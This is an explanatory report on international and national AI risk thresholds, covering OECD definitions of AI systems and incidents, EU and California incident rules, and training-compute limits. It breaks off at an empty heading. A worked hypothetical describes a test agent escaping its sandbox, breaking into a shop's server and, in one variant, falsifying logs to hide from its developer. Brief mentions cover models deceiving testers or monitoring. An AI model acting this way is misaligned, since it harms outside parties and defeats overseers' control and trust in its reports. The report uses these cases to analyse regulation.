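# International guidance on AI risk thresholds: what the OECD and other bodies aim for, and how it relates to national rules

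## What AI risk thresholds are, and which international bodies work on them

In safety regulation, a threshold is a point, set in advance, above which someone must take extra precautions. A speed limit is a familiar example, since drivers know the limit beforehand and police can check whether a car exceeds it. An AI risk threshold likewise marks the point at which a developer or government must examine an AI system more closely, add safeguards or stop. Most of the debate concerns advanced AI, meaning highly capable models or systems that can do many kinds of tasks. Laws and companies also call it "frontier" or "general-purpose" AI.

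Governments began writing such thresholds into law in 2023 and 2024, each in its own way, while international bodies looked for a shared approach. Much of the international work has taken place at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a forum of 38 countries. The OECD has defined terms, gathered opinions and collected company reports, but it has not set a threshold.

### The four main kinds of threshold

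The phrase "risk threshold" has a loose sense and a strict one. The OECD's *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2024) used it for limits of every kind. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), a white paper by academic researchers and OECD staff, distinguishes between these kinds. It defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, and uses "risk threshold" only for a limit stated in those terms.

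*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives an example of a risk threshold in this strict sense: an AI system must not raise the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a stated amount of economic damage by more than a stated number of percentage points. Older industries already use such thresholds. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant per year unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million "broadly acceptable". Between the two, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

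A capability threshold is a limit on what a model can do, usually paired with safeguards that the developer must have in place once a model reaches it. For example, a developer might commit to stronger security and misuse controls once a model can give workable instructions for acquiring a biological weapon. The developer uses a model evaluation, a test of what the model can do or tends to do, to check whether it has reached the threshold. Schuett and colleagues point out that some practitioners use "capability threshold" to mean the capability and its safeguards together, while others mean only the capability.

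A red line is a capability or behaviour considered unacceptable whatever safeguards are in place. Self-replication, in which an AI system makes working copies of itself, is a common example. The term has no agreed definition, so people who call for "red lines" can want different things.

A training compute threshold is set as a number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The EU's AI Act, for instance, sets a threshold at 10^25 FLOP (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). Many policy texts, including the OECD's consultation page, use "FLOPS" for this total, though the term normally means floating-point operations per second, a measure of a computer's speed.

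The easier these metrics are to measure, the less directly they measure harm. A developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will use before starting it, but compute is a poor guide to what the model will be able to do, and a worse one to who will misuse it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that better data or a more efficient design can also make a model more capable with no extra compute. Risk estimates address the harm itself but are unreliable. Koessler and colleagues therefore propose a different use for each metric. Compute serves as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and capability thresholds trigger the safeguards. Risk thresholds are used mainly to justify the level at which capability thresholds are set.

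### Measuring a risk and accepting it

An example with invented numbers shows how a risk threshold can determine a capability threshold. Suppose ten groups a year attempt a certain kind of attack, each with a 0.1% chance of success. The expected number of successful attacks is 10 × 0.001 = 0.01 a year, or one per century. Suppose also that a government will tolerate an increase of at most 0.005 a year. A model that helps all ten groups may then raise each group's chance of success to at most 0.15%, since 10 × 0.0015 = 0.015. The capability threshold would therefore be set at the point where a model could help the groups enough to reach 0.15%.

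Researchers can look for evidence on the number of groups, their present chances and the difference the model makes. No experiment can determine the 0.005 figure, because it expresses how much additional danger the government will accept in return for the model's other benefits. Two governments with identical evidence could choose different figures. At a meeting the OECD convened in November 2024, some experts distinguished the level of risk, which can be assessed empirically, from the tolerance for it, which is a normative matter.

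Koessler and colleagues say the value judgement includes how to weigh possible harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and how to treat uncertainty about all of these. The treatment of uncertainty is not fully separate from estimating the risk, because a cautious analyst and a relaxed one will report different risks from the same thin data. Precise figures can also hide the value judgement, a problem that experts from AI, aviation and nuclear power raised at a 2025 discussion described in the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI: Insights from the AI Action Summit*.

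Estimating the risks of AI is difficult. Aviation regulators can draw on decades of accident records, but AI developers have few past incidents to count. AI systems also change quickly and serve too many purposes for anyone to list every way they could cause harm. Some participants in the 2025 discussion were not persuaded by this objection, since nuclear power was also new when its regulators began to discuss thresholds. In December 2026, Catherine Régis, Lee Tiedrich and Sarah Bérubé wrote on the OECD's blog, in *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, that a model's behaviour in controlled tests does not always predict its behaviour in use. They suggested that governments put less weight on predicting probabilities and more on limiting the spread of harm when something goes wrong.

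A threshold may not be the right tool for every risk. Participants at the November 2024 meeting gave the speed limit as an example of a threshold that makes sense, because danger rises substantially above a certain speed. A single cut-off on the model may work poorly when risk depends mainly on who uses a system and for what.

### The international bodies

The OECD's influence comes from analysis, definitions and non-binding standards. It has no AI inspectors and cannot fine companies. Salzman observes in *The Organization for Economic Cooperation and Development's Role in International Law* that people who think about international lawmaking rarely mention the OECD.

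The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) began in 2020 as a separate initiative and joined the OECD's AI work in July 2024. According to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*, it has 46 member countries plus the European Union. Its members include non-OECD countries such as India, Brazil and Senegal, but China is not listed as a member. Ministers set its direction in a Council, and a Plenary that meets twice a year approves the work programme and endorses policy outputs. Members can agree on projects and recommendations but cannot use GPAI to impose rules on one another.

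The G7 is a group of seven large industrial democracies, and the EU also takes part. It has no permanent staff and does not pass laws, but it can quickly give a text political backing. In 2023 it agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The OECD runs the Hiroshima reporting framework, a questionnaire in which organisations describe how they apply the code.

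Only the United Nations brings in nearly every state. In *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both limited to non-military AI. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and assess the evidence each year, as the Global Solutions Initiative's *The UN reaches AI consensus* explains. The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, which Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) described as a shared evidence base for member states. Days later, the first Dialogue opened in Geneva with two days of talks among governments, companies, academics and civil society, according to Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (2026). The panel's mandate is to assess evidence, so the choice of risk limits remains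 with governments. The separate *International AI Safety Report* (2026), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, likewise assesses evidence without endorsing any particular policy.

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, has used a stronger instrument: a treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which opened for signature in September 2024. The treaty obliges the states that ratify it to assess and reduce AI risks, but lets them decide how. It contains no numerical threshold.

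Several governments have also founded AI safety or security institutes, technical teams that test advanced models. Their international network grew out of the Seoul AI summit of May 2024 and lets them compare methods and run joint tests, which could help them measure risks. But the network has no authority over developers, so what happens after a worrying test result depends on each country's law.

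The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write technical standards, including ISO/IEC 23894 on managing AI risk. Such a standard can guide a company to estimate its risks, compare them with criteria chosen beforehand and act on the result, but the company has to choose the criteria itself.

### What an OECD Recommendation is, legally

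The OECD's main AI text is its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). In May 2018 the committee now called the Digital Policy Committee agreed to form an expert group, which grew to more than 50 members from government, business, trade unions, academia and civil society. The group met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The committee turned the group's final document into a draft Recommendation, approved it in March 2019 and sent it to the OECD Council, where all member countries sit. Ministers adopted it on 22 May 2019, and the Council revised it in November 2023 and May 2024.

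The Council works by mutual agreement, so its wording has to suit every member. The Recommendation calls for AI systems that "do not pose unreasonable safety and/or security risks" and for those who build and operate them to manage risk systematically at every phase. It does not define "unreasonable", so governments with very different tolerances for risk can all accept the wording. This helps explain why the Recommendation has 47 adherents, by the OECD's count.

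An adherent makes a political commitment and is expected to do its best to meet it, but takes on no legal duty. Lawyers call this kind of text soft law. The OECD chose this form for AI, although it also has binding ones. A Decision of the Council binds every member that does not abstain, and an international agreement binds its parties.

| Type of text | Who adopts it | Legal effect | AI example |
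|---|---|---|---|
| OECD Recommendation | The OECD Council | None directly; a political commitment by adherents | The 2019 Recommendation on AI |
| Treaty | States, by signing and ratifying | Binds the states that ratify | The Council of Europe's 2024 convention |
| Technical standard | A standards body | None, unless a law or contract requires it | ISO/IEC 23894 |
| Statute or EU regulation | A legislature | Binds the people and companies it covers | The EU's AI Act |

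Non-binding texts can come to have legal consequences in a country. For example, a parliament may copy a definition from a Recommendation into a statute, or a regulator may accept a technical standard as proof of compliance.

### What shared guidance could achieve

The most modest aim is a common vocabulary. If one regulator's "capability threshold" includes safeguards and another's does not, the two can wrongly believe they agree. A further aim is comparable evidence. With similar test methods and report formats, a government could use results from abroad without repeating the work, and companies would be spared some duplication. Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie and Jonathan Salter argue in *Bridging frameworks* (2026), on the OECD's blog, that a company can reuse much of the evidence it prepares for EU rules when it fills in the Hiroshima questionnaire. The ability to use one set of evidence or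 procedures for several sets of rules is called interoperability.

The most ambitious aim is to prevent developers from avoiding strict limits by moving to countries with laxer ones. A developer that faces a strict limit in one country may train or release its model in another, and a model available online can do harm far from where its developer is based. Common terms and forms do little about this. Every country able to host a leading developer would need to apply similarly strict limits.

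The main reason to doubt that international guidance will produce common thresholds is that acceptable risk is a value judgement, and governments disagree about it. Koessler and colleagues note that risk thresholds vary between jurisdictions even in established industries. With AI, governments also weigh what they could lose by falling behind. In September 2026, a committee of the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (2026) adopted a draft resolution that treats Europe's lag behind the United States and China in AI as a concern for economic growth, digital sovereignty and democratic oversight. A government with that worry may accept risks that another would refuse. Shared ways of measuring risk would still be useful even if governments set different limits.

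So far the OECD has worked almost entirely on the measurement side. Its 2024 consultation aimed to explore the "potential approaches, opportunities, and limitations" of thresholds, and the survey that followed collected experts' views without committing any government. At the November 2024 meeting, the proposals for 2025 included a project on red lines in high-risk industries, but the discussion settled on scenarios of how AI might develop. According to the co-chairs' summary from GPAI (2026), the priorities that GPAI's ministers listed in February 2026 included better data on AI policy, computing capacity and investment, wider use of the Hiroshima framework and a policy toolkit, but not thresholds. In November 2026 the OECD's *Inside AI risk management* opened a series that analyses what organisations report under the latest version of the Hiroshima framework.

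## 2019 to 2025: the OECD's definitions of AI systems and incidents, and their use in law

The OECD's Recommendation on AI contains ten principles, five for everyone involved with AI and five for governments. Its definition of an "AI system" has influenced law more directly than the principles have, since much of its wording now appears in binding texts in Europe and the United States. The OECD later defined AI incidents. Those definitions sort events by how much harm they cause, so they come closer to thresholds.

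### What the principles ask on risk

Three of the principles deal directly with risk. The principle on human rights and fairness recommends safeguards, such as human oversight, against misuse and unintended uses. Under the safety principle, systems should work properly in normal use, under foreseeable misuse and in other adverse conditions. Under the accountability principle, which contains the call for systematic risk management, companies should also cooperate with suppliers and users where appropriate.

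In 2024, the OECD added the safeguards against unintended uses and misuse, along with a provision that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing "undue harm" or shows "undesired behaviour". This provision is structured like a threshold because it pairs a condition with a response, but the Recommendation doesn't specify how much harm is "undue" or how much risk is "unreasonable". A developer whose model deceives its testers once in a thousand trials could not use the principles to determine whether to withdraw it.

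Some of the principles also set the standard only at what is "consistent with the state of the art", so it rises as methods improve without the OECD having to revise the text. But nobody can say exactly when a company has fallen short of it.

Governments use the principles. In a report to its Council on the Recommendation's first five years, the OECD (2024) counted 1,020 AI policy initiatives in 70 jurisdictions. It found that 41 of the 46 adherents at the time had a national AI strategy, and that Korea, Italy, Lithuania and Türkiye had drawn on the principles in theirs. These figures come from a survey in which national officials report their own governments' policies. They show that the policies exist, but not what they achieved or how much risk those governments accept.

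### The 2022 classification framework

In 2022 the OECD published a framework for classifying AI systems, after a public consultation that began with the OECD's *Report for public consultation* (2021). Its purpose is to help policymakers distinguish AI applications by their potential effect on people, society and the planet. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, count 37 criteria in five groups:

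- People and planet (6 criteria), including who uses the system and whom it affects.
- Economic context (6), including the industry and how widely the system is in use.
- Data and input (9), including where the data came from.
- AI model (11), including how the developers built it.
- Task and output (5), including how far the system acts on its own.

The criteria describe a system without ranking it by danger. Autonomy, for example, has four levels, from the lowest, where the system only supports a human who acts, to the highest, where it acts with no human involved. A spam filter may be at the highest level and still be harmless.

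A UN advisory body on AI proposed in an interim report that an international institution should rate existing and upcoming models on a scale from "untenable" risk down to low or no risk. In its written input to that body in early 2024, the OECD (2024) replied that the classification framework "could be helpful to defining such risk thresholds". It proposed joint workshops on risk classification but did not suggest where any threshold should lie.

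The framework could help a government specify which systems a rule covers. For example, a government might require an outside audit of every system that acts without human approval, works in the energy industry and is used nationwide. The framework has a criterion for each of these conditions, but the government would still have to decide whether to require an audit for this combination or for a milder or stricter one.

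The framework only partly suits the UN's proposal, because it classifies applied systems, meaning AI that someone has put to a particular use, whereas the UN body wanted to rate models, including unreleased ones. An unreleased model is not tied to an industry and has few known users, so an assessor would struggle to fill in many of the 12 criteria on people and economic context. Much of the worry about advanced AI is about what a model could do in uses that nobody has tried yet.

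### The OECD definition of an AI system

The OECD revised its definition of an AI system in November 2023 and explained the changes on its blog. The definition covers only a "machine-based system", so a committee that follows written rules does not count. The system must work towards "explicit or implicit objectives". The 2019 version called these objectives "human-defined", a description that fits modern AI poorly. Developers may program a self-driving car to obey traffic rules without stating the underlying aim of protecting lives. A large language model acquires its objectives partly by imitating human writing and partly from people's ratings of its answers.

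Next, the system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". Here, "infer" means to compute an output by passing an input through a model. For example, an image recogniser passes the pixels of a picture through a neural network and produces a label such as "cat". The input can be data or rules, and can come from people or machines.

The definition gives four examples of outputs: predictions, content, recommendations and decisions. The OECD added "content" in 2023 to make clear that the definition covers systems that generate text, images or video. The outputs must be able to influence "physical or virtual environments". The OECD replaced the earlier word "real" with "physical" because a virtual environment is also real in the sense that an AI system can act on it and receive information back.

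In a final sentence, the OECD adds that AI systems differ in their autonomy and in how far they adapt after deployment. Some voice recognisers, for example, keep adjusting to their user. The OECD changed the 2019 wording, which described systems as operating "with varying levels of autonomy", because a reader might think a single system's autonomy had to vary over time.

No part of the definition depends on danger. A film recommender and a model that can plan a cyberattack are both AI systems.

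### How three legal texts adapted it

The OECD's five-year report states that both the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention adopted the updated definition. The final texts keep most of its wording, in Article 3(1) of the Act and Article 2 of the convention. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a law on advanced AI, defines a different term in wording that closely resembles the OECD's.

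| Element | OECD, 2023 | EU AI Act | Council of Europe convention | California, SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Term defined | AI system | AI system | Artificial intelligence system | Artificial intelligence model |
| Kind of thing | "machine-based system" | Same | Same | "engineered or machine-based system" |
| Objectives | "explicit or implicit" | Same | Same | Same |
| Operation | "infers" from input how to generate outputs | Same | Same | Same, as "can … infer" |
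| Examples of outputs | Predictions, content, recommendations, decisions | Same | Same | None |
| Effect | "can influence" physical or virtual environments | Same | "may influence" | Same |
| Autonomy | Differs between systems | "designed to operate with varying levels" | Same as OECD | "varies in its level" |
| Adaptiveness after deployment | Differs between systems | "may exhibit" it | Same as OECD | Not mentioned |

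Most of the changes are small. On autonomy, EU legislators returned to something close to the 2019 phrase that the OECD had just replaced as ambiguous. California's use of "model" could cause more confusion. The OECD uses the word for a component of a system, which may contain several models, but California applies it to nearly what the OECD describes as a whole system.

In each law, the definition sets only the widest range of systems the rules might cover, and legislators added narrower categories within it. California's law defines a "foundation model" as an AI model with broad training data, general outputs and many possible uses, and a "frontier model" as a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. The law's duties apply to frontier models, and the 10^26 threshold does not come from the OECD's definition.

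### Why the definition spread

The OECD was already preparing its five-year report when member countries decided to urgently update its definition of an AI system first. One reason they gave was to encourage alignment with rules then being developed in the EU and Japan. The OECD Council adopted the new text on 8 November 2023, and the European Parliament voted on the AI Act four months later. Digital Watch's *OECD's updated AI definition paves the way for EU's comprehensive AI regulation* had reported that the Act was expected to include the definition.

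The definition also had broad support. By the end of 2023, 46 states had adhered to the Recommendation, including the United States, Japan and most EU members. A legislature that used the wording could expect its main trading partners to recognise it, and companies would face fewer competing tests of what counts as AI.

Finally, the definition did not by itself require governments or companies to do anything, so governments that disagreed about regulation could still agree on the wording. This explanation and the previous one are inferences from the nature of the text and the list of adherents. The evidence on timing is firmer because the OECD stated its aim openly.

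### Incident definitions as thresholds of severity

Unlike a risk threshold in the strict sense, an incident definition applies to events that have already happened. Probability therefore matters little, and the definition has to specify how severe the harm must be for an event to count. That level of severity often determines whether a company must notify the authorities.

The OECD set up an expert group on AI incidents in January 2023. Its co-chairs included officials from the European Commission, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and the White House. After the OECD reviewed more than 30 frameworks, *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) proposed five linked definitions.

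| OECD term | What it covers |
|---|---|
| AI hazard | An event that could plausibly lead to an AI incident |
| Serious AI hazard | An event that could plausibly lead to a serious AI incident or an AI disaster |
| AI incident | An event in which AI leads to harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment |
| Serious AI incident | An event in which AI leads to a death or to serious harm of one of these kinds; disruption of infrastructure must also be irreversible |
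| AI disaster | A serious AI incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope |

The AI may cause the harm directly or indirectly, through its development, use or malfunction. Perset and Aranda count intentional misuse as use. They place psychological harm under health and financial harm under property. Harm can occur before anyone deploys a system, for example when a developer infringes copyright while training a model. A near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not, is a hazard.

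These definitions contain no quantities. Perset and Aranda note that seriousness depends heavily on context and that each jurisdiction may define it differently. The definition of a hazard does involve probability, but only through the word "plausibly", which one regulator might apply to anything an expert could imagine and another only to outcomes with a real chance of occurring. The definitions rank events by severity but leave governments to decide where each level begins.

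The OECD's blog post *Name it to tame it*, which accompanied the definitions, presents this flexibility as deliberate. Regulators would share reference points and still choose which incidents and hazards to address. This makes agreement easier, but two countries could report very different numbers of "serious" incidents after identical events.

### The 2025 reporting framework

The common reporting framework of 2025 built the definitions into a form for reporting incidents. Perset and colleagues began with 88 possible criteria from four sources, including the classification framework and the OECD's portal on product recalls. They kept the 10 criteria that appeared in at least three of the sources and added 19 others that they considered essential. Five of the form's eight sections come from the classification framework's five groups, so those categories can now be used to describe incidents.

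Only seven of the 29 criteria are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's connection to the event, details of the person reporting, supporting material, the type of harm and the severity. The country, the date and the name of the AI system are optional. This makes it easier for an outsider to file a report, but the reports may be hard to match with one another.

The person reporting an incident rates its severity by choosing one of the OECD's five levels or writing in another. The form does not state how many injuries or how much damage would make an incident serious. Perset and colleagues expect reporting to differ between countries, and suggest that policymakers could study the differences to learn how people in different places perceive incidents. They designed the form to complement national reporting rules, not replace them. It gives no guidance on preventing or correcting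 harm.

### "Serious incident" in the EU and "critical safety incident" in California

The OECD took its definition of a serious AI incident largely from a draft of the EU's AI Act. The Act's final definition of a "serious incident" covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The OECD's definition also mentions labour rights, intellectual property and harm to communities.

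The Act does not define a plain "incident" or require anyone to report one. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains the term by citing the OECD's definitions of an incident and a hazard. The Commission also aims to align its reporting with the OECD's framework "wherever possible".

The draft covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and it is more specific about severity than the OECD. Any condition that requires a hospital stay can be serious harm to health. Damage to property is serious if the owner can no longer use the property for its purpose, and the damage should exceed 5% of the purchase price. A disruption of infrastructure may be irreversible if physical equipment has to be rebuilt, or if essential records are lost and cannot be reliably restored. Breaches of fundamental rights count only if they interfere significantly with those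 rights on a large scale, although the Act does not use the word "serious" for them.

The Commission favours the narrow reading because authorities would otherwise receive reports they need not act on. This argument is strong for common, minor failures but weaker for rare and extreme harms, where regulators have few past accidents to study and near misses may be the best evidence available. Including hazards, as the OECD does, would capture that evidence, but a regulator that required reports of every hazard could receive more than it could read.

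A separate article requires providers of general-purpose models that the Act treats as a "systemic risk" to report serious incidents "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Recital 115, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, refers to incidents caused by a model's "development or use", which suggests that an event during testing could count.

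California's "critical safety incident" has a different structure. The law lists four kinds of event involving a frontier model:

- Someone gains access to the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), alters them or steals them without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of the model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
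- The model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The law quantifies how severe the harm must be but puts no figure on how likely it must be to count as "foreseeable and material".

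### One case under each definition

Suppose a developer is testing an AI agent, a model that can take actions on a computer, in an environment meant to keep it off the internet. The agent finds a way out, guesses a password and enters the server of an unrelated furniture shop. It reads a few product files and changes nothing, and the developer stops it an hour later. Nobody is hurt, but the shop pays a contractor €5,000 to check the server. The details are invented, but developers disclosed real escapes from test environments in 2026.

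This event is an AI incident under the OECD's definition, which covers development as well as use. The shop's bill is a financial harm, which Perset and Aranda include under property. If the shop had lost nothing, the event would have been a hazard, because a break-in could plausibly lead to harm. It might also be a serious hazard if the agent could just as easily have entered a hospital's systems, depending on how broadly "plausibly" is read.

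The case is probably not a serious incident under the EU's definition. It causes no death or injury and disrupts no infrastructure. The files contain no personal data, so it is hard to argue that there is a large-scale breach of fundamental rights, and the shop can still use its server. The Commission's draft guidance would not formally apply to a general-purpose model under test, but it is a useful guide to how officials read the definition.

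The answer is less clear for companies that sign the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which providers can use to show that they comply with the Act. According to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories must report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach. If a break-in of this kind counts as such a breach, a signatory might have to report it. On a narrower reading, the five-day deadline applies only to events that already meet the Act's definition.

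As described, the case does not count as an incident under California law. The developer lost control of its model, but the law also requires death or bodily injury. Nobody stole the model's weights, and the damage was far below $1 billion.

Two changes to the story affect the results differently. In the first, the agent enters a hospital's server and permanently destroys patient records, but no patient is harmed. In the second, it enters the furniture shop's server as before but falsifies its activity logs to keep the developer from noticing.

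| Definition | Original case | Patient records destroyed | Logs falsified |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD "AI incident" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OECD "serious AI incident" | Probably not | Probably | Probably not |
| EU "serious incident" | Probably not | Probably | Probably not |
| California "critical safety incident" | No | No, unless the damage exceeds $1 billion | Possibly |

The lost records could be reportable in the EU as a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, but not in California unless there was also an injury or enormous damage. The false logs could be reportable in California, where deceiving the developer can be enough if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and the test was not designed to provoke it. The EU's definition does not cover them, because deception is not on its list of harms. A developer can therefore learn little about its duty under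 one law from the other.

### Whether a shared definition leads to a shared limit

Officials from several governments worked together on the OECD's definitions, and wording moved from the OECD to the EU and back. The OECD and the EU now list nearly the same kinds of serious harm. This gives some reason to hope that governments might later agree on how much of each harm is too much.

But agreement has weakened as the definitions have come closer to setting a limit. The meaning of "AI system" is nearly uniform across the OECD, the EU and the Council of Europe, while the lists of harms differ somewhat more. The OECD left each jurisdiction to decide when harm becomes serious. The Commission drafted its own tests, and California set thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. California's law is an especially clear example because it combines a description of AI close to the OECD's with a measure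 of catastrophe that has no counterpart in the OECD's definitions.

Limits also lack most of the conditions that helped the definition of AI spread. A limit creates duties, which can be costly for a country's own companies, and governments differ on how much risk to accept. So the success of the definition is weak evidence that a common limit will follow.

The OECD offered legislators a finished definition of AI, but never a figure for acceptable risk or serious harm. Nobody knows whether the EU or California would have used such a figure if it had been available when they wrote their laws, so their laws are not evidence that a common limit is impossible.

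## 2023 to 2024: the first training compute thresholds in law

In October 2023, President Joe Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which required developers to report to the US government on any model trained using more than 10^26 operations. Within six weeks, EU negotiators had provisionally agreed on a training compute threshold of 10^25 operations for the AI Act.

### Why governments counted compute

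Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defended the choice on largely practical grounds. Developers can't test what a model can do until it exists, but they can estimate its training compute earlier because they reserve tens of thousands of chips, and the money to pay for them, before training starts. The AI Act's recitals also rely on the fact that training "takes considerable planning which includes the upfront allocation of compute resources" (as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons). Advance notice gives a government time to ask for measures that matter during training, such as protection against theft of the model.

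Compute is also measured as a single number. Developers with different chips can count operations in the same way, an advantage Hooker (2024) acknowledges in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, an essay otherwise critical of the thresholds. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) argues that a test with several qualitative parts would leave companies unsure whether a law applied to them.

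Outsiders can also check how much compute a developer used to train a model. A cloud company that rents out chips knows how many a customer used and for how long, without needing to see the model's design or training data.

Finally, compute tracks spending, so a high threshold leaves out universities and small firms. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024), Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, estimated that the chip time would cost about $10 million for 10^25 operations and about $104 million for 10^26, including an extra 50% for bugs and failed runs. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gave a higher figure for 10^25, "tens of millions of Euros". Such estimates depend heavily on the assumed chip, its rental price and how efficiently it runs.

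### Estimating a model's compute

For a language model of the usual design, a rule of thumb gives the total:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to predict what comes next. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter.

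Training a hypothetical model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is 3.6 times the EU's threshold but a little over a third of the American one.

Total training compute can also be calculated by multiplying the number of chips by the time they ran and the speed they actually reached. Clark assumed that an Nvidia H100, a leading chip of the time, sustains about 8 × 10^14 operations per second, or 40% of its maximum. At that speed, training the hypothetical model would take 12.5 million chip-hours, or about 26 days on 20,000 chips. At Clark's price of $2 per chip-hour, it would cost $25 million.

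*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an outside study for the European Commission's research centre, recommends that developers report both estimates. A large gap between them could reveal a mistake or a false declaration.

### The American threshold of 10^26

The order had a general threshold of 10^26 operations and a lower one, 10^23, for models that learned mainly from biological sequence data such as DNA. A developer training a model above either threshold had to tell the government about its training plans, the security of the model's weights and the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The order didn't require developers to run those tests. Heim and Koessler thought it would push companies to do so anyway, because a developer with no results to report would look irresponsible.

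The Secretary of Commerce had to define the technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly. The 10^26 figure applied until the Secretary defined them.

Hooker points out that neither the order nor the AI Act justifies its number. The best clue to the American figure is the amount of compute used to train the largest models in 2023. OpenAI was rumoured to have used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, then its most capable model, which would put the threshold about five times higher. Understanding AI's *Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained* called the threshold arbitrary and expected it to catch the next generation of models from OpenAI and its competitors.

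According to KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous*, the drafters of compute threshold rules acknowledged that the rules were an imperfect starting point for separating the best current models from more powerful successors. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* interprets the aim more modestly, as getting four leading developers to talk to the government about their plans. The exact compute threshold hardly mattered for that purpose.

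By July 2024, no developer had officially reported a model above 10^26, but at least one biological model had already passed the lower threshold for biology. Hooker cites xTrimoPGLM, which used six times that much compute, and finds no clear sign that models near or above the biology threshold were more dangerous than earlier ones. A developer could also avoid this threshold by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data.

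*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) describes the threshold in a US executive order as the first working compute threshold. It lasted less than 15 months before President Donald Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. His June 2026 order uses a classified benchmarking process to identify the models it covers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

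### The EU threshold of 10^25

Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It may then argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk.

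The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria such as its number of users and the quality of its training data. The threshold therefore mainly determines who has the burden of proof, which falls on the provider for models above 10^25 and on the Commission for models below it.

| | US Executive Order 14110 | EU AI Act, Article 51 |
|---|---|---|
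| General threshold | More than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations" | More than 10^25 floating-point operations |
| Threshold for biological models | More than 10^23 operations | None |
| Immediate effect | Duty to report to the government | Presumption of systemic risk, which the provider can contest |
| Who could change the figure | The Secretary of Commerce | The European Commission |
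| Later history | Rescinded in January 2025 | Still 10^25 in the text of 27 July 2026 |

The EU's threshold of 10^25 became public during the final negotiations on the Act. On 7 December 2023, Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) relayed a press report that a compromise text contained the figure. The Commission later said the threshold was there "to capture the most advanced models". Erben and colleagues also think negotiators probably chose it to match the leading models of the time, and it is just below the rumoured training compute of GPT-4. Hooker suspects that the American order, issued weeks before the EU figure became public, had shaped the EU's discussion.

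People immediately disagreed about whether the threshold was too high or too low. On 9 December, the legal scholar Hacker (2023) called it too high because he knew of only GPT-4, possibly Google's Gemini and one or two other models above it. Clark predicted in March 2024 that the EU would have to regulate far more companies than it expected, since many could afford a $10 million training run. The two views are compatible because Hacker was describing the models of 2023 and Clark was forecasting later ones. Clark's forecast has held up. Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) that tens of models were likely to cross the threshold within months.

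### How counting rules change the result

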